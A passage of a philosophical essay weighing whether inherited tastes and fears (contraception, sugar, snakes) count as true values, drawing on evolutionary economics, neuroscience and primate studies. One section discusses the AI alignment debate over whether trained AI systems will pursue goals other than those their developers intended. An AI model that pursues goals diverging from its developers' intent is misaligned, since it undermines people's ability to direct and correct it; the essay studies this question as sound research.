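| Taking a lifelong vow of celibacy | Lowers it | Honours it |
| Donating sperm anonymously | Raises it | Forbids it |

Natural-law purposes differ from evolved functions because natural law, the tradition behind the teaching, starts from an account of human nature and of what is good for people. Thomas Aquinas argued this way in the thirteenth century, without any idea of natural selection. Evolved function, by contrast, depends only on ancestral history. If biologists discovered that sexual pleasure spread among humans mainly because it kept parents together, they would have to revise their account of its evolved function, but the Pope would not have to revise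 the encyclical. Natural-law purposes, unlike evolved functions, are also meant to guide choices.

Some Catholic philosophers reject arguments from biological function. Germain Grisez, in *Contraception and the Natural Law* (1964), denied that using an organ against its natural function is wrong in itself. He opposed contraception because, he argued, it sets the will against the good of new life.

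Goetz presents Catholics as siding with evolutionary preference where most of his readers side with organismal preference. Once we separate the two kinds of purpose, Catholics no longer fit that description, and it is hard to find anyone who does. Even Alexander, who came closest, did not tell people to follow their reproductive interests. So the fact that few people call contraception an error may show only that few care about fitness as such.

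### Whether "evolutionary preference" names anything

The phrase does refer to something real, the evolved function of a disposition. But a function can be described in several ways, just as the frog's signal could mean "fly" or "food". In our ancestors, sexual desire led to conception, and through it to surviving children, grandchildren and copies of genes, and these results usually occurred together. A couple who stop after two children have satisfied an evolutionary preference for offspring but fallen far short of one for as many gene copies as possible. Goetz's term does not specify which standard applies.

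Kaj Sotala raises a deeper objection in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He argues that selection does not aim at fitness at all, because fitness is only a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 carry one copy along with one for darkness, and 16 carry two for darkness. He lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are therefore

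$$\frac{5400}{120} = 45 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5$$

The breeder wanted light moths, not fit ones. The fitness figures measure how strongly his choices favoured light moths, and dark moths would have had the higher fitness if he had preferred them. Sotala says the same calculations apply when birds do the choosing. Birds eat more of the light moths on sooty trees and more of the dark ones when the air clears. *Concepts of fitness and selection* gives this view some support. It argues that fitness, under each of four major definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, and that the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness.

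The commenter leogao replied that the two cases have different causal structures. The breeder's choice of a colour makes that colour fit, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. It is therefore reasonable to say that natural selection favours whatever helps survival and reproduction, even though the traits it favours keep changing.

Leogao seems right that this pattern is more than a by-product of the arithmetic, though a pattern in what spreads is still not a preference. Without this pattern, we could not explain why dark moths spread in sooty places and light ones in clean places.

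Sotala also questions the view that contraception shows a desire for sex that no longer serves its evolved purpose. Sex alone was never enough to leave descendants, because human babies die without care. People therefore also evolved desires to have children and care for them, and they have always weighed these desires against other things. Sotala cites anthropologists' reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 78 per cent of people had or wanted children.

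If he is right, Goetz's division of the case is too neat. It puts sex on the organismal side and children on the evolutionary side, but children belong on both, because many people want them for their own sake. A couple who use contraception until they can afford a child are deciding when to satisfy two preferences of their own, rather than choosing an organismal preference over an evolutionary one.

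### Did humans fail at a goal?

The same example is common in debates about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the usual argument. Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and although it favoured genetic fitness, the people it produced do not try to maximise their fitness. Developers should therefore not expect an AI to adopt the goal they train it for.

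Nate Soares, an AI researcher, defends the claim about humans with imaginary offers. One is to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does more for your fitness. Another is to kill you and replace you with something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept both at once. Soares grants that people love their children, but he doubts that they care whether their children have genomes. He thinks a small difference between what a creature values and what its training favoured could become very large once the creature is powerful enough to reshape the world.

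*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, argues that if natural selection had been an engineer trying to make a species that reliably pursued one outcome, the large differences between people's values would be a bad sign. It also argues that human kindness arose from particular shortcuts in the evolution of primate brains, which AI training need not repeat.

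Sotala draws almost the opposite lesson. Humans evolved to care about children, sex and status, among other things, and still do despite enormous changes in technology. He thinks training an AI towards a fixed goal is more like selecting people to care about their children than like selecting them for fitness, so he takes human history as weak evidence that trained goals can last. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts humans as a success, because their intelligence greatly increased their numbers. This claim is about results, so it does not contradict Soares, who was talking about what people try to do.

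After leogao's reply, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument. He accepts the weaker one, that a disposition can persist when it no longer has the effect that led to its selection, so developers cannot assume that an AI will do what they intended in new conditions. He rejects the stronger one, that human behaviour no longer has any connection to what selection favoured, so we should expect an AI to depart just as far from what its developers intended. Contraception is good evidence for the weaker version but poor evidence for the stronger one, because most people still want the things that selection led their ancestors to want, including children. Neither version justifies calling humans a failure, because selection did not set them a task. An AI can fail at a task because its developers do set it one.

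### What makes the case easy

Most people would judge the contented couple's story less favourably if a few details changed. Suppose the woman takes the pill because she wrongly thinks it protects her from infections. Her mistake could harm her. Or suppose a man puts off having children until it is too late and then regrets it. He may have misjudged what he wanted. Or suppose a husband has a secret vasectomy while telling his wife that he hopes for a baby. He knows the facts and gets what he wants, but he has wronged her.

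In all these versions, sexual desire has the same evolved function, and contraception or surgery prevents the result that selection favoured. Since the verdict changes while this mismatch stays the same, the verdict must depend on something else. The original couple have no relevant false belief, do not regret what they do, and harm nobody. Goetz suggests that we do not call them mistaken because we side with organismal preferences. These three facts explain our judgement at least as well and, unlike his suggestion, do not commit us to approving of every other inherited liking. A person who eats sweets every evening and regrets it every morning is also acting on an organismal preference.

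## The taste for sugar, fat and salt

Goetz extends his argument from contraception to food. Ancestral humans who liked sugar, fat and salt tended to eat well because these tastes led them to scarce, nourishing foods. He argues that if people who use birth control make no error, then the liking for sugar, fat and salt is also "a true human value" and not a faulty guide to nutrition. He thinks anyone who applies this rule consistently can never try to improve themselves, because the rule "defines our present selves as optimal".

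"Nutrition" only loosely describes what these tastes once helped people get. Sweetness and fattiness indicated energy, but people have no comparable taste for most vitamins. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* points out that bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts reliably supplied, and that our taste buds don't detect what is missing.

### Why enjoyment attaches to sweetness

A person who wanted only to be well nourished, and knew which foods would help, would eat honey in a famine but refuse a third slice of cake. Several economists have tried to explain why natural selection did not produce people like that.

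One reason for inborn tastes is that nobody has enough children to learn from them which foods are best. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes an individual who repeatedly chooses between two sources of food with unknown yields, like a gambler with two slot machines. More food leads to more offspring. An individual born with a scale of how good each amount of food is can soon tell which source is better, whereas one who waited to see which source led to more children would often guess wrong. Robson develops this model in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* and shows that a simple rule using such a scale is enough for evolutionary success, even if the individual has no beliefs about probabilities.

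Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a small example. Option A brings one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B has the odds reversed. An individual tries each option once, commits to whichever brought more children, and tosses a coin if they tie. The probability of committing to A is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{9}=\frac{2}{3}$$

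A third of these experimenters therefore settle on the worse option, but individuals born with a liking for A never do. After the trial, individuals born with the liking average 1.67 children and experimenters average 1.56. At those rates, the ratio of individuals born with the liking to experimenters doubles in about ten generations.

Inborn tastes contain no information about current local conditions, such as where this year's berries are. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) distinguish between the information that food is good for survival, which comes from ancestral history, and the information about where food is, which the individual can observe. In their model, a person who enjoys food for its own sake and uses local knowledge to get it can make the best choice available without knowing why food matters. Such a person would also give up some expected offspring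 for more food.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that it would be far harder for selection to give people correct beliefs about food than to give them useful tastes. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the degree of liking that works best, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy children. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require a much more elaborate brain. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that basic grammar, which people seem partly equipped for from birth, would fit into a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

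Their model shows how much enjoyment selection should attach to eating. An agent can accept or reject a meal, and then either survives long enough to reproduce or does not. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference that eating makes to the chance of survival, and $\delta$ the agent's estimate of that difference. If survival is worth 1 to the agent and the act of eating is worth $y$, the agent eats when

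$$y+\delta>0$$

An agent who always judged correctly would do best with $y=0$, and would eat only for the results. When agents misjudge, selection favours the value of $y$ for which

$$E\{\Delta\mid\delta=-y\}=0$$

The left-hand side is the average true benefit of eating among agents who are exactly undecided about whether to eat. If it were above zero, a little more enjoyment would lead them to eat meals that were good for them on average. Enjoyment therefore makes up for errors in close decisions and need not match the food's overall value.

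Suppose, using invented figures, that people in the old environment underestimated the benefit of sweet food by 3 percentage points because they did not allow for the next famine. Then $\Delta=\delta+3$, and the formula gives $y=3$. In the new environment no famine comes, so the same estimates are correct and $\Delta=\delta$, but the taste has not had time to change.

| Illustration: the same sweet food in two environments | Old environment | New environment |
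|---|---|---|
| Eater's estimate of its effect on survival | −2 | −2 |
| Enjoyment of eating it | +3 | +3 |
| Decision | Eats | Eats |
| True effect on survival | +1 | −2 |

The eater in the new environment lowers her chance of survival, but it isn't clear that she is making a mistake. Her enjoyment is part of what she is trying to maximise, and it outweighs the harm she correctly expects. The model therefore explains why her taste no longer serves its evolved function, but it doesn't settle Goetz's question about value.

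Samuelson and Swinkels suggest one way the taste for sugar, fat and salt could mislead someone. They treat a strong liking for an act as evidence either that it served our ancestors well or that people's own judgement about it was usually poor. A pregnant woman might reasonably take her craving for pickles as a sign that pickles are good for her. The urge to put on 20 pounds before winter deserves less trust, because we have good reason to think that famine is now less likely. This seems right about the evidence. Someone who learns that sweetness no longer marks a scarce food loses one reason to eat cake, but the pleasure of eating it can still be a reason, even if it indicates nothing about nutrition.

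These models show that a taste for means would be advantageous under certain constraints, not that our ancestors acquired it this way. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios overlook useful distinctions made in other evolutionary work, and that including them somewhat changes the picture of human behaviour. It is also easy to attribute a utility function to a creature that may not have one. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest in a footnote that moths seem to have a utility for flying towards light, but Fabian and colleagues' recordings point to a levelling reflex instead. Robson and Robalino distinguish utility that merely describes behaviour from utility that exists as brain activity and drives choice. There is at least some evidence that sweetness has utility of the second kind.

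### A real preference that something else outweighs

A commenter on Goetz's post, wuwei, accepted the conclusion that Goetz thought would embarrass people. Wuwei held that liking fatty, sugary and salty tastes is a real human preference, but that people also care about their health, which may outweigh taste. Someone can therefore value sweetness without valuing an unhealthy diet all things considered.

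Goetz replied that he had said people resolve such cases this way, except that "an entire, consistent, locally-optimal energy-minimizing set of values" outweighs the taste, rather than a single value. He compares a person's values to a network that settles into a state with little conflict between its parts. A man who gives up doughnuts may care about his health, but he may also dislike waste, have friends who eat salad and want to look slim. Among people who admire plumpness and show affection by feeding each other, someone with the same taste might keep eating them.

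Wuwei has to concede that the taste has some weight, so the man would have a reason to eat a doughnut if it were harmless. Goetz has to concede that a preference can be real and still be outweighed. This undermines his claim that counting organismal preferences as true values would prevent people from improving themselves. A woman who values both sweetness and health, but health more, has a reason to train herself to drink tea without sugar.

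Neither Goetz nor Wuwei says how much weight each preference should get. Goetz's network describes how a conflict might end, but a heavy drinker's values can also settle into a stable state, so stability does not show that he has weighed them well. Wuwei talks of weights, but we would still need to say what makes one weighting better than another.

Goetz also worried that an AI built to have human values would have to like sugary tastes itself. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, answered that the AI should instead want people to experience those tastes. Similarly, a host without a sweet tooth can care whether guests enjoy their pudding.

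*Adaptation-Executers* treats chocolate much as wuwei treats sweet food. Yudkowsky likes the taste and shows no wish to stop liking it. But he wishes chocolate were less harmful, and would accept either a redesigned chocolate or a redesigned biochemistry.

### What the preference is for

Artificial sweeteners offer a partial version of the redesigned chocolate. Wuwei used them to argue that the preference is for the taste and not for sugar, since people like diet cola almost as much as ordinary cola, roughly to the extent that the sweetener imitates sugar. Mice show a similar preference. In *Gender-specific alteration of energy balance and circadian locomotor activity*, ordinary mice could drink from two bottles, one of which contained saccharin, which supplies no energy. Males took about 79 per cent of their drink from the saccharin bottle, and females 89 per cent.

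The mice show that sweetness can attract an animal even without sugar. But animals can also learn to prefer flavours that regularly precede a supply of energy, so sweetness may not be all they seek in sugar. What people want from sugar may depend on the occasion. A dieter is pleased to learn that her drink contained no sugar, while a cyclist who needs fuel halfway up a mountain has good reason to feel cheated.

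Wuwei suggested going further and limiting the preference to the experience of seeming to eat the food. Goetz asked whether a button that produced the experience of eating ice cream would be just as good, and Vassar said it would. Goetz called this wireheading, a term for stimulating the brain's reward system directly instead of getting the things that normally activate it. Nancy Lebovitz, another commenter, replied that the button would be a problem only if it became a person's main value, and that otherwise it was no different from other fun.

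The button would probably satisfy someone who wanted only a sweet taste after dinner, but not a father who wanted to share an ice cream with his daughter on the beach. We also can't identify his preference by listing the ingredients, since he would hardly accept a bowl of sugar and lard as a substitute. He wants several things from the ice cream, and offering him a sweetener tests only whether sugar is one of them.

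Salt is different because its appeal varies with the body's need for it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats normally drank little of a salty solution but licked it vigorously when they were short of sodium. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, even a sound or sight that an animal has linked with unpleasant saltiness becomes attractive when the animal lacks sodium.

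In these rats, the organismal preference follows the evolutionary one fairly closely, because they seek salt when they need it. The connection is looser in people, because modern diets contain so much sodium that deficiency is very rare. Someone who salts their chips is almost certainly not correcting a shortage.

### Wanting and liking

Under Goetz's rule, our true preferences are the ones that bring pleasant experiences, but what motivates a creature can differ from what it enjoys. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues believed wanting and liking always went together. Like most researchers at the time, they thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food.

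To test this, the researchers needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal worked for food. They used rats' immediate reactions to tastes, as *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes. Rats, much like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The researchers used a toxin to destroy dopamine-carrying nerve fibres. Rats with severe damage of this kind stop seeking food and starve unless someone feeds them. Yet *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* reports that losing up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions did not reduce the rats' liking reactions to sweet tastes.

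Raising dopamine increases wanting. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites studies in which rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet rewards and ate more, although changes in dopamine did not reliably alter liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) reports that drugs blocking dopamine receptors reduced how much people said they wanted more of a food, but not how much they said they liked it.

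A facial reaction is indirect evidence of pleasure, and researchers disagree about what dopamine does. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments in which altering dopamine did not change which food animals preferred when both were freely available, but did change how hard they would work for the preferred one. On that reading, dopamine affects how much effort an animal will make, not which food it prefers. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning* argues that wanting normally matches how rewarding something is, and that mismatches occur mostly when drugs or disorders interfere. Most people who reach for cake probably both want and enjoy it.

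*'Liking' and 'wanting' in eating and food reward* suggests that some cases of obesity and binge eating may involve excessive wanting, triggered by the sight or smell of food. Suppose a man finishes a bag of crisps every night but barely enjoys them. His preference for crisps is strong if we measure it by his motivation to eat them, but weak if we go by his pleasure. Goetz's rule would not count much of this craving as a true value, so accepting the rule does not commit us to approving of all compulsive eating.

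Selection might favour such a gap between wanting and liking. Psychologists have found that people routinely choose things as though they would enjoy them more than they do. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this may solve a problem in motivating choices over time. Samuelson and Swinkels offer a related explanation of temptation. Cashews are easy to leave in the pantry but hard to resist in a bowl on the table. A person may be happiest with no cashews in sight, less happy eating them, and least happy looking at them without eating. In one of their numerical examples, selection gives the agent an enjoyment of $1/8$ from eating and a penalty of $1/4$ for refusing food within reach. Food within reach therefore has a pull of $3/8$, only a third of which is enjoyment.

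### Appetite and "food noise" on GLP-1 drugs

Drugs such as semaglutide and tirzepatide imitate gut hormones released after meals, including GLP-1. They let researchers see what happens when a person's appetite changes while the food around them stays the same.

*Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity* (2025) reports a six-week randomised trial. At the start, the 37 people on tirzepatide ate about 926 kilocalories at a test lunch. After three weeks, they ate 523 fewer, while the placebo group ate 11 more than at the start. The tirzepatide group also reported less desire for sweet, salty and fatty foods before eating than the placebo group did. But they were less hungry in general, so the trial does not show that tirzepatide weakens the taste for sweetness in particular.

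The effect on eating can last for months. *Nutrition Strategies for Next‐Generation Incretin Therapies* summarises a 28-week trial in people with type 2 diabetes. By the end, those on tirzepatide were eating about 310 kilocalories less at lunch than those on a placebo. Effects on the brain may not last as long. In a small study of liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug, patients' brains responded less to pictures of food after ten days than the brains of patients on insulin. The differences had gone after 12 weeks, according to *Examining the Omission of Dietary Quality Data*.

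Many patients describe the change as a quieting of "food noise". Ortiz-Martínez (2026), in *Food Noise in Obesity*, uses the term for frequent, persistent or intrusive thoughts about food, which may be unwanted or distressing. Researchers have published two questionnaires to measure it, but Ortiz-Martínez finds too little evidence that either can reliably detect the effects of treatment. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* (2026) followed 38 adults for three months and found that their cravings for sweet and savoury foods fell. It had no control group and used an unvalidated questionnaire, so its evidence is much weaker than that of the randomised trials.

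Suppose a woman takes one of these drugs, stops craving biscuits and is glad. Her craving was still a preference, because it led her to seek biscuits flexibly, going to the shop when the tin was empty. Her gladness at losing the craving does not show that she never wanted biscuits, just as people's gladness when lunch removes their hunger does not show that they never wanted to eat.

Her gladness is better evidence about whether the craving was one of her values, but how strong that evidence is depends on when she formed her opinion. If she already resented the craving and took the drug partly to get rid of it, the evidence is stronger, because she rejected the craving while she still felt it. If she became glad only afterwards, the drug may have changed her judgement as well as her appetite. A drug that ended a man's love of music might leave him content with silence, but that would not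 show that he had never valued music.

It also matters what the drug took away. In Samuelson and Swinkels's terms, it might remove the penalty for leaving a biscuit on the plate, the enjoyment of eating it, or both. The trial's ratings of desire and measurements of lunch don't show which. If the woman still enjoys a biscuit on Sundays, she has lost only an unwelcome craving. If she no longer enjoys biscuits at all, she has also lost a pleasure she may have valued, though she can still think she is better off.

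## The fear of snakes

People can enjoy a biscuit without believing anything about it, but someone who is afraid of a snake usually thinks it could hurt them, and they may be wrong. We therefore have to ask whether their fear reflects an unusual preference or a false belief.

Goetz supposes that the shape and motion of snakes trigger people's fear of them. In his terms, people would then have an organismal preference against all snakes but an evolutionary preference against only venomous ones. He imagines a world full of "friendly cybernetic snakes" and argues that anyone who counts organismal preferences as true values must treat prejudice against these machines as a value to preserve, which he expects readers to find absurd.

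Snakes are still dangerous in much of the world. Snakebites kill about 125,000 people each year, according to *Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* (2025), but very few of them in Central Europe. Fear of snakes is therefore useful to a farmer in India but mostly useless to an office worker in Vienna.

Goetz's division also leaves out the fact that people themselves want to avoid venom, just as many people want children for their own sake, so the preference against venomous snakes isn't only evolutionary. People may dislike snakes as such, or they may dislike being hurt and treat a snake's shape as a sign of danger. In the second case, learning that the mechanical snakes are harmless gives people a reason of their own to stop avoiding them.

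### Monkeys that learned fear from videos

Goetz also asks whether monkeys' fear of snakes is an instinct, a preference or something they learn. Monkeys raised in the wild usually fear snakes, while those raised in laboratories usually don't. Laboratory monkeys can learn the fear by watching a frightened monkey. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether they would learn to fear flowers in the same way.

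Cook and Mineka filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one. To make the comparison fair, they edited the film so that the monkeys watching it would see the same monkey show exactly the same fear, apparently of either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers.

In the first experiment, 22 laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version or the other. Over 12 sessions, each monkey had the chance to see 144 minutes of apparent fear. The researchers then put toy snakes or flowers in an open, clear box that the monkey had to reach over to get food. They timed the reach, up to 60 seconds, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing and clutching the cage. Before the videos, both groups had reached over these objects about as quickly as over wooden blocks. Afterwards, the snake group hesitated and showed distress, while the flower group still reached quickly.

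The second experiment used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit with 20 other monkeys. Each monkey saw a model that seemed afraid of one toy and calm with the other. Those that saw fear of the crocodile came to fear it, but those that saw fear of the rabbit came to fear neither toy. Watching a frightened monkey was therefore not enough to make them wary of the crocodile. In a related experiment, Cook and Mineka found that monkeys learned to use videos of flowers as a cue for food about as fast as videos of snakes, so flowers are not simply harder for monkeys to learn about.

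These results count against an inborn fear of snakes, because the monkeys began without one. They support a prepared tendency, in which monkeys learn to fear snakes from evidence that doesn't make them fear flowers. The toy snakes did not move by themselves, so their shape was enough for the monkeys to learn the fear without the motion that Goetz mentions. It is less certain that selection by snakes produced the tendency. Cook and Mineka acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of snakes preying on these monkeys' ancestors, and suggest testing primates that evolved where no snakes preyed on them.

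Goetz's three options can therefore all be partly right. The monkey inherits a readiness to learn, learns the fear from others, and ends up with an aversion. If people are similar, children who grow up among friendly mechanical snakes and calm adults might never acquire the prejudice that Goetz thinks we would have to preserve.

### Infants, children and adults

People are harder to test, because most adults have heard frightening things about snakes. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, tested six-month-old infants instead, measuring how much their pupils widened, a sign of arousal, when they looked at pictures. The researchers matched each snake with a fish of the same colour, size and brightness.

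When 16 infants saw pictures of both snakes and fish, their pupils widened by an average of 0.16 millimetres for each kind. The researchers thought the infants' reaction to the snakes might have carried over to the fish, so they showed snakes to one new group of 16 and fish to another. The averages were then 0.29 millimetres for snakes and 0.17 for fish, a difference that was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.04$).

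The evidence from infants is weak and comes from small groups, and arousal is not the same as fear. Denzer (2018), in a commentary also titled *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, objects that a successful prediction does not prove the hypothesis behind it. He adds that Hoehl and colleagues offer no zoological or fossil evidence for the ancient threat. The infants' reactions fit a prepared tendency, but they could also mean that infants find snakes interesting.

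Older children don't clearly show the pattern seen in monkeys. In *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013) showed children aged 6 to 11 pictures of snakes, flowers and other things, some paired with frightened faces. The children became more afraid of whatever they saw with the faces, but the effect was mostly similar for snakes and harmless things.

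In studies of adults, researchers pair pictures with mild electric shocks, then show the pictures without shocks and measure how quickly the fear response fades. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) report that it fades quickly for flowers but persists for snakes. Cook and Mineka describe this as the most consistent finding in such research, but note that some studies failed to reproduce it. The monkey experiments remain the clearest evidence of a prepared tendency, because the researchers knew what the monkeys had and had not seen.

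### Why false alarms can pay

Error management theory explains why selection might favour a fear that is usually wrong. An animal that sees a long, thin shape in the grass can err by fleeing from a stick (a false alarm) or by ignoring a snake (a miss). When it can't see clearly, it can reduce its misses only by accepting more false alarms. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* that where one error was regularly more harmful to our ancestors than the other, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. Smoke alarms work on the same principle, since a false alarm over burnt toast is less harmful than a missed fire.

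Let $p$ be the probability of danger, $C_F$ the cost of a needless flight and $C_M$ the cost of missing a real snake. Staying put then costs $p\,C_M$ on average, and fleeing costs $(1-p)\,C_F$. Fleeing is better when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a needless flight does 1 unit of harm and failing to flee from a dangerous snake does 99, the animal should flee whenever the probability of danger is above 1 per cent. Suppose it meets 100 shapes, each with a 2 per cent chance of being a dangerous snake. If it always flees, it will on average run needlessly 98 times, for 98 units of harm. If it always stays, it will on average make only two errors, but they will do 198 units of harm.

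The threshold falls quickly at first. It is 50 per cent when the two errors are equally harmful, 10 per cent when a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and 1 per cent when it is 99 times as harmful. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) shows that this holds more generally, so even a modest difference in harm can make an animal very cautious.

Haselton and Nettle give an example in which sticks are nine times as common as snakes. If missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the animal should flee even when a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. Given how common sticks are, the odds against a snake are then 45 to 1. But if snakes are rare and nearly harmless, the animal should need strong evidence before it runs. The theory therefore predicts caution only where misses were harmful. Researchers have applied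 it to many other dispositions, including generosity towards strangers.

These losses in ancestors' fitness explain why a fear might have spread, but a person's own losses may differ. The office worker in Vienna may lose more by refusing to walk in the woods with her friends than she gains in safety.

Fox (2024) describes a version of the theory in which people inherit an ability to learn from experience and other people which errors are harmful, instead of fixed biases. In that version, people in Goetz's imagined world would gradually become less cautious about snakes.

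### Two minds that behave alike

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". McKay and Efferson object that this conflates two kinds of bias. Someone has a behavioural bias if they make one kind of error more often than the other. They have a cognitive bias if their beliefs depart systematically from what the evidence supports. An animal that flees from many sticks has a behavioural bias, but not necessarily a cognitive one.

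Suppose that Anna and Beth are walking through long grass. Anna judges the danger accurately and thinks that missing a snake would be 99 times as bad as running from a stick. Beth thinks the two errors are equally bad, but she inflates the odds of danger 99 times. The odds are the probability that the shape is dangerous divided by the probability that it isn't, or $p/(1-p)$. Each woman flees when the odds she believes in, multiplied by how much worse she thinks a miss is, come to more than 1:

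$$\text{Anna:}\quad \frac{p}{1-p}\times 99 > 1 \qquad\qquad \text{Beth:}\quad \left(99\times\frac{p}{1-p}\right)\times 1 > 1$$

The two conditions are the same, so Anna and Beth flee from exactly the same things.

| True chance of danger | Anna's estimate | Beth's estimate | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 33% | Stay |
| 2% | 2% | 67% | Flee |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | Flee |

Anna is cautious only because she strongly prefers to avoid bites, and Beth only because she has a false belief. If "bias" means a departure from the facts, only Beth is biased, although an observer could not tell this by watching them walk. A third walker could overestimate the odds by a factor of 9, think a miss 11 times as bad, and behave just like them. McKay and Efferson add another variable, the walker's belief about whether one error is worse than the other, and show that infinitely many combinations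 would make someone more cautious. The same difficulty arises whenever someone tries to infer values from behaviour alone.

McKay and Efferson think selection would generally favour minds like Anna's, because accurate beliefs are the best basis for decisions. Beth's false belief works well when she decides whether to run, but it could mislead her when she decides where to build a house. They conclude that selection would favour an inflated belief only if something prevented an accurate one.

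Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, suggest several such constraints. A brain that exaggerates danger might take fewer resources to build, respond faster, or have been easier to evolve from existing parts than one that works out probabilities and consequences. An exaggerated belief could then be useful without being true. DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick, in *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, similarly argue that people evolved to make adaptive inferences rather than ones that conform to logic.

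In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) similarly distinguish cognitive biases from outcome biases, and argue that cognitive biases can be optimal but outcome biases are not. Beth's beliefs are false, but if a miss really is 99 times as bad, she flees exactly when she should. Marshall and colleagues also warn that evidence about cognitive biases is hard to collect because people experience them subjectively.

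### How to tell them apart

The simplest test is to ask each woman how likely the shape is to be a dangerous snake. When the true chance is 2 per cent, Anna will say 2 and Beth will say 67. Some experiments of this kind suggest that real people are partly like Beth. Haselton and Nettle cite studies in which people saw pictures, received some electric shocks, and then estimated how often each kind of picture came with a shock. People overestimated this for snakes and spiders, but not for flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets.

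People have good reason to connect outlets with shocks, so if participants were only drawing on what they knew about everyday dangers, we would expect them to overestimate the shocks for outlets too. But the effect was strongest in people who already feared the animals, so some may have been reporting how frightened they felt. And someone who overestimates shocks in a laboratory may not overestimate the danger of a snake-like shape in the grass.

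Bets give people a reason to report their beliefs accurately. Suppose someone offers each woman an even bet of one pound on whether the shape is a dangerous snake, and a third person goes to check. The risk of a bite doesn't affect the winnings, so Anna should bet against a snake and Beth should bet on one.

McKay and Efferson show that such a test needs careful design. In an experiment by Wilke and Barrett, people playing a computer game guessed at each step whether they would find food, and they guessed as though finds came in streaks. But the sequence was as random as coin tosses, so expecting streaks paid as well as any other way of guessing. McKay and Efferson suggest telling players in advance that there will be 50 finds and 50 failures. After two finds, only 48 of the remaining 98 steps are finds, so a player with accurate beliefs should bet on a failure. Researchers could do the same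 with snake pictures and shocks.

Some new information can also separate Anna from Beth. Suppose a reliable guide tells them that the chance of danger is 2 per cent. Anna already knew this and still flees, while Beth lowers her estimate from 67 per cent to 2 and stays. If the guide says only that snakes are twice as common as they thought, both double their odds of danger and continue to behave alike. If the guide says that the snake is certainly harmless, both stay, because 99 times zero is zero. Anna and Beth would therefore also behave alike around Goetz's friendly snakes, once they knew the snakes were friendly.

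The test also assumes that Beth accepts the figure of 2 per cent. If she exaggerates everything she hears about snakes, she may turn it back into 67 per cent. A high estimate doesn't always show a bias either, since someone whose neighbours have been bitten may have good evidence for it. McKay and Efferson note that people who start from different but reasonable beliefs should come to agree if they see the same evidence for long enough. Animals are even harder to test, because nobody can tell them a probability. If a monkey's fear is a single signal that both indicates danger and makes it retreat, as Millikan suggests for simpler creatures, the monkey may resemble neither Anna nor Beth.

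### Knowing better and still fleeing

Some people avoid snakes they know are harmless. Suppose Clara does not fear the mechanical snakes but finds them repulsive to look at. Of the three women, only Clara has the preference that Goetz's example requires, since she dislikes snakes whether or not they are dangerous. People like her may be common, since Hoehl and colleagues cite surveys in which more than a third of adults reported a strong dislike of spiders and snakes.

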